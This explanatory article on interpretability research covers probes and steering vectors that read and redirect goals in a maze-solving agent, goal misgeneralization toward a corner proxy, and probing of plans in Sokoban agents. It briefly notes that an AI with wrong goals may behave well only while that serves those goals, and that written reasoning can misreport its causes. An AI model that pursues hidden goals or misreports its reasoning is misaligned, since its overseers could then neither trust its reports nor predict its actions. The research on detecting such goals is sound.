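# Reading and editing goals inside trained networks, and whether commitments could be read the same way

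## What it means to find a goal inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers choose a training signal, such as a reward for reaching an exit, and training keeps whatever numbers earn high scores. Nobody writes down the resulting goal. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from the computation inside it. Some of this research looks for a place in the network where a person could see what goal the system pursues, and perhaps change it.

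The main practical reason to look for a goal inside a network is to predict its behavior. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that understanding a system's goals makes it easier to foresee what it will do in untested situations. Tests alone can mislead because of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. The maze agent they studied was trained in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. In other mazes, it sometimes finds its way to that corner and ignores the cheese. During training, heading for the corner earned almost the same reward as heading for the cheese, so the agent's behavior there gave little evidence of which goal it had learned.

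Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets aside the question of whether a system with a goal must have a mind. His example is a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 whether or not it has a mind. A thermostat's goal is about as easy to find as a goal could be, because anyone can read the dial, turning it changes the temperature of the room, and nothing else in the device sets the target. A trained network has no dial, and it is an open question whether training sometimes builds something that works like one.

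### From observation to action

A policy network is a neural network that takes in what an agent observes and outputs probabilities for its next action. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small one. An image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies the numbers in a patch by its own weights and adds up the products, which gives a new grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The network has three such layers in sequence, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and sets negative numbers to zero after each one. Without this step, the stack could compute no more than a single layer. The network unrolls the last grids into a list of 9,216 numbers, reduces that list to 512, and maps the 512 to four scores, one per action. The softmax formula turns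 the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, the world changes, and the computation starts again on the next image.

A language model fits the same description loosely: its observation is the text so far, and its "action" is the next piece of text.

A network's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every input. This network has 4.8 million of them, nearly all in the step from 9,216 numbers to 512. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they change with every input. Chalmers relates the two to an old distinction between standing and active attitudes in minds. Someone asleep still has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, while a judgment someone is making right now is active. He suggests that a network's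 standing attitudes would be in its weights and its active ones in its activations.

A channel is one grid of activations in a convolutional layer. Because the filters slide over the image, a position in the grid usually corresponds to a position in the image, so a channel can work as a rough map. One layer halfway through the maze agent has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. A concept can also be spread across many activations and channels. A layer's activations form a vector in a space with one dimension per activation, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, which is a fixed combination of many activations that increases when the concept is present.

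### Reading and editing activations

Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations, labels each input "yes" or "no" for the concept, and fits a list of numbers, one per activation, that best separates the two groups. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network.

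Suppose a toy layer has three activations, and the probe fitted for the concept "the target is to the left" has weights (1, −0.5, 2) and a constant of −2. On one input the activations are (2, −1, 0.5). The dot product is 2×1 + (−1)×(−0.5) + 0.5×2 = 3.5, and subtracting 2 leaves a score of 1.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.82. On another input the activations are (0.5, 1, 0.25), so the score is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. The probe classifies the first input as "left" and the second as "not left".

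A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to activations to change behaviour, often the difference between two runs of the network. With the same numbers, the run with the target on the left minus the run without it gives (2, −1, 0.5) − (0.5, 1, 0.25) = (1.5, −2, 0.25). Suppose a third input, also with no target on the left, has activations (0, 1, 0.5) and a probe score of −1.5. Adding the steering vector changes the activations to (1.5, −1, 0.75) and raises the score to 1.5, and the network finishes its computation from the edited numbers. Mini and colleagues made vectors in this way from runs on the same maze with and without cheese. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and added the probe's own weights to its activations instead of a difference between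 runs.

In the toy case, arithmetic guaranteed that the probe's score would rise. But whether the agent then turns left depends on whether the later layers use that direction.

Resampling, another kind of edit, replaces some activations with those from another input to test what information they carry. Suppose a group of channels seems to carry only the target's position. Copying their values from a maze with the target elsewhere should change where the agent goes. Copying them from a different maze with the target in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, and if it does, the channels carry something else as well.

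### Target, plan and disposition

A claim to have found an agent's goal can refer to its target, its plan or its disposition. The target is where the network currently represents the cheese as being, and the plan is the route the agent will take to get there. The disposition is whatever makes the agent go for the cheese rather than the corner. The target and plan must change when the cheese moves, so if the network represents them, it does so in activations. The disposition stays the same from maze to maze and may exist only in weights. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of experiments on an agent in the survival game Craftax, starts from the possibility that an agent has no goal stored in its activations but still has weights that favour some actions over others in a goal-like way.

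Edits to the three have different consequences. Changing the represented target sends the agent to a new place, but it still seeks cheese and is wrong about where the cheese is. Only a change of disposition would make it pass by cheese that it has located correctly. Chalmers makes a related point about AI safety. A network may represent a war or an earthquake because it predicts one or because it aims at one, and finding that the concept is active does not show which is the case.

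They also differ in how easy they are to check, because a probe needs labels to learn from. For the target, the researcher can get labels by looking at the maze. For the plan, the researcher can wait until the episode ends, as Bush and colleagues did when they labelled each square of the Sokoban board by what the agent went on to do there. The disposition has no comparable source of labels. Chalmers gives this as a reason why probing works for belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, since it is unclear how to train the probe without independent information about what the goal is.

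### Three tests, from weak to strong

Three tests give increasingly strong evidence that a network contains a goal. The first is decodability, which means that someone can decode the goal from the activations. The second is control, where changing what was decoded changes the network's behaviour. The third is exclusivity, where nothing else drives that behaviour. A thermostat's dial passes all three tests.

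A probe that decodes a goal from a network's activations doesn't by itself show that the network computed that goal. Chalmers reports the standard complaint that correlations are easy to find, one of the limitations that Belinkov (2021) reviewed in *Probing Classifiers*. Activations are computed from the observation and retain much of its content, so a probe may compute the answer from that content itself. A baseline probe trained on the raw observation tests for this. If it does equally well, the high score reflects how easy the question was. Bush and colleagues made this comparison for an agent that plays Sokoban. Their smallest probes had 160 parameters, far too few to solve a level, yet they predicted the agent's future moves and box pushes far better from its activations than matching probes could from the board, which suggests that the network had done more than encode the board.

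For the Craftax agent, by contrast, probes for its likely goals were accurate but no better than the baselines, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. The write-up concludes that the agent does not represent those goals explicitly. The tie alone is not evidence for or against this, since a network could represent a goal that an observer could also guess from the screen. The conclusion gets some support from the fact that steering with the same probe vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

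A second safeguard comes from work on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on what the network contains. They train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe to get a measure they call selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a high score reflects the probe's capacity. The control has to fit the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will help when copied into another run. Early states help more often than late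 ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes still beat it in all 50 cases at the layers the paper concentrates on.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B grid mazes in text form and trained decoders to extract its next ten moves from its activations. The decoders were large enough that they might have navigated the maze themselves. To guard against this, the researchers made each decoder output all ten moves at once, so that it could not build later moves on earlier ones. They also compared decoders of different sizes, since a decoder doing its own navigating should improve as it grows, and found no consistent improvement. The best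 decoder correctly predicted the next move 66 per cent of the time just before the model acted, against 25 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that the activations contain some plan, but weaker evidence of how much the model had worked out, because random guessing is easier to beat than a decoder trained on the maze itself.

A goal can be decodable from a network without controlling what the network does, and this is clearest in robots. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies that follow written instructions by changing the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach in the same scene. Probes on two of the policies recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. Yet in simulations of four policies, the robot went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, depending on the policy, and for the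 new one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. The instructions did affect the robots, since replacing them with a random sentence cut success rates, often severely. The probes read the network's representation of the instruction, where the object's name had just gone in. Their success shows that the name was still present there, but leaves open whether the part of the network that moves the arm ever uses it.

Control can also fail because the edit is poor. Arghal and colleagues decoded the approximate position of the goal square, but swapping activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves. Swapping them at all layers together did, when done at the right places in the text. The information may be copied so widely that editing it at any one point has little effect, so a failed single-layer edit is only weak evidence against the claim that the model uses what the probe found.

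Exclusivity is the hardest to establish, because the researcher has to rule out mechanisms they have not found. One useful check is to compare the effect of an edit with the effect of the real change it imitates. Mini and colleagues could steer the maze agent by editing channels that track the cheese, but moving the cheese itself steered it more strongly, so the agent must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that their edits did not touch. If the two effects had matched, that would have supported exclusivity, but only in the mazes they tried.

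### Search, heuristics and commitments

How far a goal can be isolated depends on what kind of computation produces the behaviour. A search generates candidate plans, evaluates them and picks one. Bush and colleagues use a similar criterion for planning, which requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. A heuristic is a learned rule that links a kind of situation to a kind of action without comparing plans, such as "when a monster is adjacent, attack". A large enough collection of heuristics can behave much like a search, so Bush and colleagues did not rely on the agent's performance alone to decide whether it was planning.

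The distinction between search and heuristics matters for editing because a search has to evaluate plans against some criterion, and if that criterion is stored in one place, a person might be able to replace it. Proposals for retargeting rely on this possibility to change what a network pursues by editing its internals, without retraining it on the new goal. If the network uses heuristics instead, "get the cheese" may be only a summary of what hundreds of separate rules tend to produce, with no single item to replace.

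An agent makes a commitment by binding its future choice so that another party can rely on it. Suppose a buyer's software agent must pay before a seller's agent ships the goods. The buyer needs to know what the seller's agent will do once it has the money and gains nothing more by shipping. The seller's agent can promise to ship, but the promise is just more output. A good record covers only past situations, and the next one may differ, perhaps because the sum is larger. Arghal and colleagues also point out that a system with the wrong goals can behave well as long as doing so serves those goals, so the record may not reveal what the agent's goal is. Asking the agent to reason aloud helps less than one might hope, because such reasoning often misreports what led to the answer, a problem Chalmers also discusses.

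Reading the network would, in principle, avoid these difficulties, since the weights that will produce the later choice already exist when the buyer has to decide. But the buyer needs to read a disposition, and for goals in that sense there are no known correct answers to check probes against. The buyer also needs that disposition to be nearly the only thing that determines the choice, because finding an intention to ship gives little assurance if another part of the network can override it once the payment arrives.

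## The maze-solving agent and its cheese-tracking channels

The maze agent is a good first case because anyone can see where the cheese is, so it is easy to check whether the network's activations follow it. Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network, but others had already used small edits to change what an agent goes after. In their first post on the project, they credit Hilton and others, who had made an agent in the platform game CoinRun blind to particular objects. Hilton's group found its edits with an optimisation procedure, while Mini's group designed theirs by hand.

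### How the agent came to favour the corner

The network came from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used a maze game from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. The cheese can lie anywhere in the original game, but in their main version it always lay in the top-right corner. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and walked to the corner.

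They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region at the top right, and varied the size of that region. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then only a rough guide to where the cheese was.

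Langosco's group trained fifteen networks, one for each region size from 1×1 to 15×15, and Mini and colleagues chose the 5×5 one. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it takes in a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or standing still. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. The agent, drawn as a mouse, starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares.

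Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through an unfamiliar environment. One is a mixture of agents that each try to earn some reward, and the other is a mixture of arbitrary rules for moving. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but its path is more probable under the reward-seeking mixture. The researchers calculated this in a small grid world for a path to the goal's former location. The negative log-probability was 14.1 under the reward-seeking mixture and 30 under the other (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so it counted as incompetent rather than as pursuing the wrong goal. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and for the mazes they relied on where the agents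 went.

Their CoinRun experiments show why it matters which part of a network one reads. The CoinRun network, like the maze network, has two outputs. One picks the moves, and the other, called the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the critic came to give its highest estimates near that wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the position the critic rated highest. Someone who read the goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

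The 5×5 agent's fault is less clear-cut than that of the agent trained on a fixed corner. Walking to the corner would not have earned it full reward in training, because the cheese could lie on any open square of the region. A commenter under the first post by Mini and colleagues concluded from this that training had produced several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others. The team had expected the same from shard theory, the hypothesis behind the project, which holds that a trained agent has many learned influences on its behaviour, each active in situations like those where it once led to reward. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a July 2023 follow-up on the same network, offers a simpler guess, that the agent first learned to head for the corner and training stopped once it was getting the cheese reliably, before the old habit had gone. The two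 accounts are compatible, and neither has direct evidence from the course of training.

### Predicting the choice between cheese and corner

Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behavior. In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which one it is heading for. They therefore focused on mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Of 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the 5×5 training region.

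The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of each maze and turns the total into a probability. With three features, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes it had not seen, removing a little over a third of the baseline's errors. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. All three had negative weights, meaning the agent was less likely to get the cheese as each distance increased.

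Features like these overlap heavily, which can make regression weights unreliable. The first post included a fourth feature whose weight had the opposite sign from what the team expected, and a reader warned that it might be an artefact. The team refitted the model on many random splits of the data and random subsets of the features, and kept only the three features whose signs stayed the same. They ask readers to trust the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

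The distance from the cheese to the corner has the best support, since accuracy falls from 82.4 to 75.9 per cent without it. Dropping either of the other two factors lowers accuracy by less than a point. This weakens the team's claim that visual closeness attracts the agent even after accounting for the number of steps. The claim is interesting because an agent trained only to collect reward quickly should respond to steps alone, but leaving out straight-line distance to the cheese lowers accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. In the sister networks, the weight on that distance was zero for the 3×3, 11×11 and 12×12 regions and slightly positive for the 14×14 one. In a second set of 10,000 mazes, including it did not help in some of the regressions. The effect may be real in the 5×5 network, but the evidence that it is a general feature of such agents is thin.

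The regression shows that the choice depends on the layout of the maze. From this the team infer that the network pursues several goals depending on context, but the statistics would fit a single crude rule just as well, such as "head up and right, and turn aside for cheese that is near enough". Telling these apart requires looking inside the network.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team then looked at the layer of 128 channels about halfway through the network. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, noticed channel 55 while going through the channels that responded most to the presence of cheese. It had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent seek the cheese slightly but reliably less, with no other visible effect on its behaviour. The team watched all the channels while moving the cheese around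 in a maze editor, and picked out eleven whose positive values moved with the cheese.

The researchers chose these channels by eye, and a channel can look like a map of the cheese even if the network doesn't use it as one. Tracking the cheese also takes little computation. A convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the image, so an activation halfway through the network depends mostly on the part of the image around it. A channel that only responds to a yellow patch would follow the cheese just as well.

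To find out whether the rest of the network uses the channels to locate the cheese, the team resampled all eleven together. They took the replacement values from mazes with different walls, some with the cheese in the same place and some with it elsewhere.

Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. Using values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11 per cent. One would not expect the first figure to be near 100, because a new cheese position often calls for the same move and the agent often ignores distant cheese. The second figure should have been zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues take the 11 per cent as a sign that the channels also affect behaviour weakly through something else.

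A second measurement gave a less favorable result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes no real difference for the random channels, as expected. It does for the cheese-tracking channels, but most of the disturbance occurs even when the cheese has not moved. The team conceded that this effect was weaker than they would have expected if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suggested that they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves, which would raise both figures. They also noted that the average would not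 show whether there were many tiny shifts or one large shift at a square that matters. That is a good reason to put more weight on the decision-square result, since the position of the cheese should matter at a fork.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

If later layers read the position of the cheese from these channels, then writing a false position into them should send the agent there. At every step, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square of the maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The network then computed its moves as usual. In many mazes the agent walked to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

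The researchers had tuned the value 5.5 by hand on one maze, but the effect held in other mazes too. They could steer the agent about as well after replacing the channel's usual pattern with a single positive peak and the same mildly negative value everywhere else, and the real cheese then attracted the agent slightly less. The agent therefore seems to respond mainly to the peak, with the negative values around it mattering little.

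The edit worked reliably for targets towards the top right but much less so elsewhere, and in some mazes the agent's most likely route did not change at all. One team member guessed that in the largest mazes they could send the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time, but stressed that nobody had calculated these rates.

To measure the effect across whole mazes, the team needed a score that allows fair comparisons between near and distant squares. The probability of walking straight to a square is the product of the probabilities of each correct move, and that product shrinks with every extra step, even for an agent that rarely goes wrong. They therefore took the geometric mean, the *t*-th root of the product for a route of *t* steps:

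P = (π₀ × π₁ × … × πₜ₋₁)^(1/t)

Here π₀ is the probability that the agent makes the correct first move, π₁ the correct second move, and so on. Suppose the route has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36, and the normalised path probability is its cube root, 0.71. A six-step route with the same three probabilities repeated twice has a product of 0.13, but its normalised path probability is also 0.71.

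On 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average per-move probability of 0.647 along the route to the target, taken over all squares. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. The gain compounds over a route. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to the target 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695. (These are not success rates, since a real agent can take a wrong turn and come back.) Across maze sizes, editing more channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was stronger.

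Real cheese on the target square still drew the agent more strongly than any of these edits, so the team thinks the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations across neighbouring positions in each channel, while the edit sets one value per channel to a round number. The edit might therefore have a weaker effect even if cheese affected behaviour only through the eleven channels. A cleaner test would copy the natural values of all eleven channels from a run with cheese on the target square and compare the effect with that of moving the cheese itself. The resampling experiment comes close to this, but the team did not score it in the same way.

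Targets far from the direct route between the start and the top-right corner were harder to reach by every method, but the edits raised the probability of reaching a square no matter how far it was from that route. The agent was still drawn to the top-right corner when the team changed where the cheese appeared to be. When they copied activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead, as it tends to when real cheese is far away.

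### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's first successful edit was cruder, and changed the entire layer at once. Write A(m, c, s) for the layer's activations in maze m, with the cheese at c and the agent at s. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes while the agent is at its starting square:

cheese vector = A(m, c, start) − A(m, no cheese, start)

At every later step the researchers add α times this vector to the activations, so α = −1 subtracts it. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to move towards the cheese at decision squares. Adding it (α = +1) had no noticeable effect. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size. This made the agent somewhat incoherent, so the effect does not come from disturbing the network in general.

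At the starting square the result is trivial, since subtracting the difference leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. But the agent still tends to walk past the cheese as it moves, even though its activations change and the vector stays the same. Convolutional layers help explain this. If the activations around the cheese depend mostly on that part of the image, they will be much the same wherever the agent is, unless it is close to the cheese.

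Turner, who supervised the project, made the second vector after Grietzer noticed that the agent was more drawn to the top right when an open path led to the extreme corner of the grid. Let m′ be the maze m with such a path opened up:

top-right vector = A(m′, c, start) − A(m, c, start)

The formula in the main text of the paper has the two mazes in the opposite order. Its appendix and Turner's write-up both subtract the original maze from the altered one, which fits the results. Adding this vector makes the agent more likely to head for the top right. In some mazes, the unedited agent stops at a dead end short of the corner, while the edited one reaches the corner. Subtracting the vector has almost no effect, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

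So one vector works only when the researchers subtract it, and the other only when they add it. Grietzer proposed that the first, the cheese vector, may affect the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting it would then signal that no cheese is there, while adding it would signal that cheese is definitely there, which changes little if the network has already detected it.

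The algebra suggests that the same explanation could extend to the second vector. At the starting square, adding the top-right vector to A(m, c, start) gives A(m′, c, start), the activations of a real maze with an open corner. Subtracting it gives 2A(m, c, start) − A(m′, c, start), which need not match any maze. The same holds for the cheese vector with the signs reversed. Turner's toy example has activations of (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the vector is (1, 1). Subtracting it from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), the no-cheese state, while adding it gives (2, 4), which matches neither state. On this reading, an edit works when it puts the network in the state it would be in if the maze were different, such as one without the cheese or with an open corridor. The reverse edits would add cheese that is already present or remove a corridor that is already absent.

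Top-right vectors made in small mazes sometimes drew the agent towards the middle of larger ones. This fits the reading that the vector marks a place in the picture, since a small maze has padding around it that puts its corner nearer the centre. Another transfer fits less well, because the vector acted more like a general push up and then right. That result suits the team's own suggestion that the network tracks some "priority" for the corner and that the vector raises it.

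The two vectors also work together. Adding one while subtracting the other made the agent both ignore the cheese and go to the corner, which surprised the team, who had thought the edits might interfere with each other. Turner saw this as a reason for optimism about steering language models the same way. It is a weaker reason if both edits work by changing what the maze appears to contain, because a maze can have both no cheese and an open corner.

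### Where the cheese is, or whether to want it

Under the first post by Mini and colleagues, a reader asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation rather than as its belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that "motivation" here is shorthand for a computation that draws the agent to a part of the maze that depends on where the cheese is. In this sense, changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location is one way of changing its motivation to seek the cheese. Another reply pointed out that channels 55 and 88 steer the agent in much the same way, while channel 42 has a more local effect, perhaps mainly near the top-right corner. Each channel might therefore gate a slightly different computation that favours the cheese under slightly different conditions.

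A cheese vector computed in one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, however different the walls are. If subtracting the vector made the agent want cheese less, the effect should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector should also make the agent want cheese more, but it does nothing. In most of the mazes the team examined, subtracting the vector led to much the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image.

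The single-activation edit fits the same pattern. The agent treats the false cheese like real cheese, going to it when it is near the usual training region and often ignoring it when it is far away. The rule for weighing cheese against corner seems to be intact, but applied to a false cheese location. In the previous section's terms, the team changed the agent's target and left its disposition alone.

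There is weak evidence that subtracting the cheese vector does more than blind the agent to one spot. In a few mazes, the agent behaved differently when the vector was subtracted than when the cheese was hidden. The finding about channel 42 also suggests that some of these channels may do more than encode a position. But nobody has shown an edit that removes the cheese as a goal while the agent still registers it correctly.

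The reader who raised the question said it matters for more capable agents. In a maze, a false belief about where the cheese is can bring the agent to any square that the edit can reach. But a more capable agent might make complicated plans, and editing its picture of the world would then not reliably get it to do a particular kind of thing, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. The team member agreed that such edits were not a practical way to control very advanced systems, and said the aim was to understand how learned motivations are built.

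The paper summarizes its result by calling the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Redundancy has good support in one sense, since eleven channels visibly track the same object. But the channels don't behave like identical copies. If they were copies and later layers followed the majority, changing one would have no effect, yet a single edit in channel 55 can draw the agent away from real cheese. Each channel seems to have its own influence on where the agent goes. The evidence for "distributed" is that editing more channels works better and that real cheese has an unexplained advantage over the edits. "Retargetable" is true within limits, mostly for squares near the route that the agent already prefers. The edits change the place the agent seeks, but they don't remove its tendency to head for the corner.

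The position of the cheese passes the first of the three tests set out earlier and partly passes the second. It clearly fails the third, since the corner still influences the agent's moves whatever these channels contain.

### From a map to a move

The eleven channels don't explain how the network uses the cheese's location to choose a step. *Localizing goal misgeneralization*, by a participant in the ARENA training programme, looked at the last convolutional layer, just before the network flattens its grids into a list. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese goes up in one and right in the other, and looked for the channels whose activations differed most between them. Channel 121 had a high total activation when the route went up, and channel 73 when it went right. In this layer the high values lay only around the agent's position, so these channels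 seem to register which way to go rather than where the cheese is.

When the agent was at a decision square in mazes like those from training, a high total in channel 121 almost certainly meant that the cheese was up, and the agent went up. When the cheese was outside the training region, a high total usually occurred with the cheese in another direction, but the agent still went up in about 95 per cent of cases. Channel 73 behaved almost identically for moves to the right. When its total was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the agent went right 98 per cent of the time, although right led to the cheese in only 33 per cent of cases and to the corner in 65 per cent. Apparently, a high value in either channel causes the final layers to move the agent in that channel's direction, whether the value came from the cheese or the corner.

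*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* tests whether channel 121 causes the agent to move up by setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The edited agent found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, against 40 per cent for the unedited network. This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but it is weaker evidence about goals. An agent starting at the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so almost anything that discourages upward moves ought to help. Setting sixteen influential channels to zero changed the action probabilities a great deal, but in the maze shown the agent would still have gone to the cheese.

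The proposed explanation for these results is that many separate components each push for a move, some in response to the cheese and some to the corner, and that the last layers add up the pushes and follow the larger total. If so, the middle of the network holds a fairly legible record of where the cheese is, but no single later place holds "get the cheese" as opposed to "get to the corner". None of the experiments found the network generating routes and comparing them. A participant in the discussion of the first post suggested applying the cheese-vector trick at each layer in turn and seeing where it stops working, to look for the point where the network goes from seeing to choosing.

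### Other networks and later work

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same team. Turner tried the cheese vector on the sister networks that Langosco's group had trained with other region sizes, after predicting with 80 per cent confidence that it would visibly work in at least half of them. It worked in every network that goes out of its way for cheese, though the effect was messier in the 14×14 network. The 1×1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to remove, and the 2×2 network does so too rarely for a clear result. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all these networks share an architecture, a game and a training method, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of agents.

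Work since 2024 seems to have pursued the questions without repeating the edits. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) return to a mouse in a maze with cheese that is usually in one corner, and ask how to train an agent that doesn't learn to head for the corner instead of the cheese. They call a maze distinguishing if an agent that heads for the corner can miss the cheese and lose reward. Suppose a share α of the training mazes are distinguishing, and scale rewards so that no maze is worth more than 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. If one maze in a thousand is distinguishing, the loss is at most 0.001, and training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible score may well stop at such an agent. That agent will fail in deployment if most mazes there are distinguishing.

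Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training mazes that maximize the agent's regret, the gap between its reward in a maze and the best reward possible there. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the mazes available to the adversary. In their experiments, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods did so less often, though they didn't always find the agent that the theory describes. The guarantee depends on being able to build mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and to reward the agent correctly in them.

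An argument of this kind gives some assurance about what an agent will do without finding the goal inside it. The maze experiments show part of how an agent works internally but guarantee nothing about the rest. Other researchers have since trained maze agents on two goals in sequence, as in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Bush and colleagues, who cite the maze study, chose a puzzle in which an agent has to plan its moves.

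## Readable plans in agents that play Sokoban

The maze experiments found where a network represents the cheese's location, but they found no planned route to it. Sokoban is a better game in which to look for a plan, because a player who doesn't look ahead soon gets stuck. The player walks around a small grid and has to push four boxes, one square at a time, onto four target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into the wrong corner makes the level impossible to finish. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

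### An agent that computes before it moves

The agent in these experiments is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three convolutional layers keep activations from one step to the next, which gives the network a memory. Each layer has 32 channels with the same height and width as the board, so every square has its own 32 activations in each layer. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, for nine layers of computation in total. Each run is called a "tick", and the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick.

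Training is model-free, meaning that no part of the system is designed to predict what the board will look like after a move. Systems designed to plan usually have such a part. MuZero, for example, learns a model of its environment and searches it before acting. A DRC agent learns from reward alone. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and took away 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when they get extra time before the first move. Both facts suggest planning but don't prove it.

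### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network whose channels line up with the board would store its plan in the same way, with separate information at each square. They tested for two concepts:

- Agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving the next time it steps onto the square.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will push the next box that leaves the square.

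Each concept gives a square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. A probe reads the 32 activations at one square in one layer, scores each label with a separate list of weights, and outputs the label with the highest score. Running the same probe on all 64 playable squares produces a map of arrows. Suppose the box probe gives "right" on the square where a box stands, "right" on the next square, "down" on the one after that, and "never" everywhere else. The agent then plans to push that box two squares to the right and one square down.

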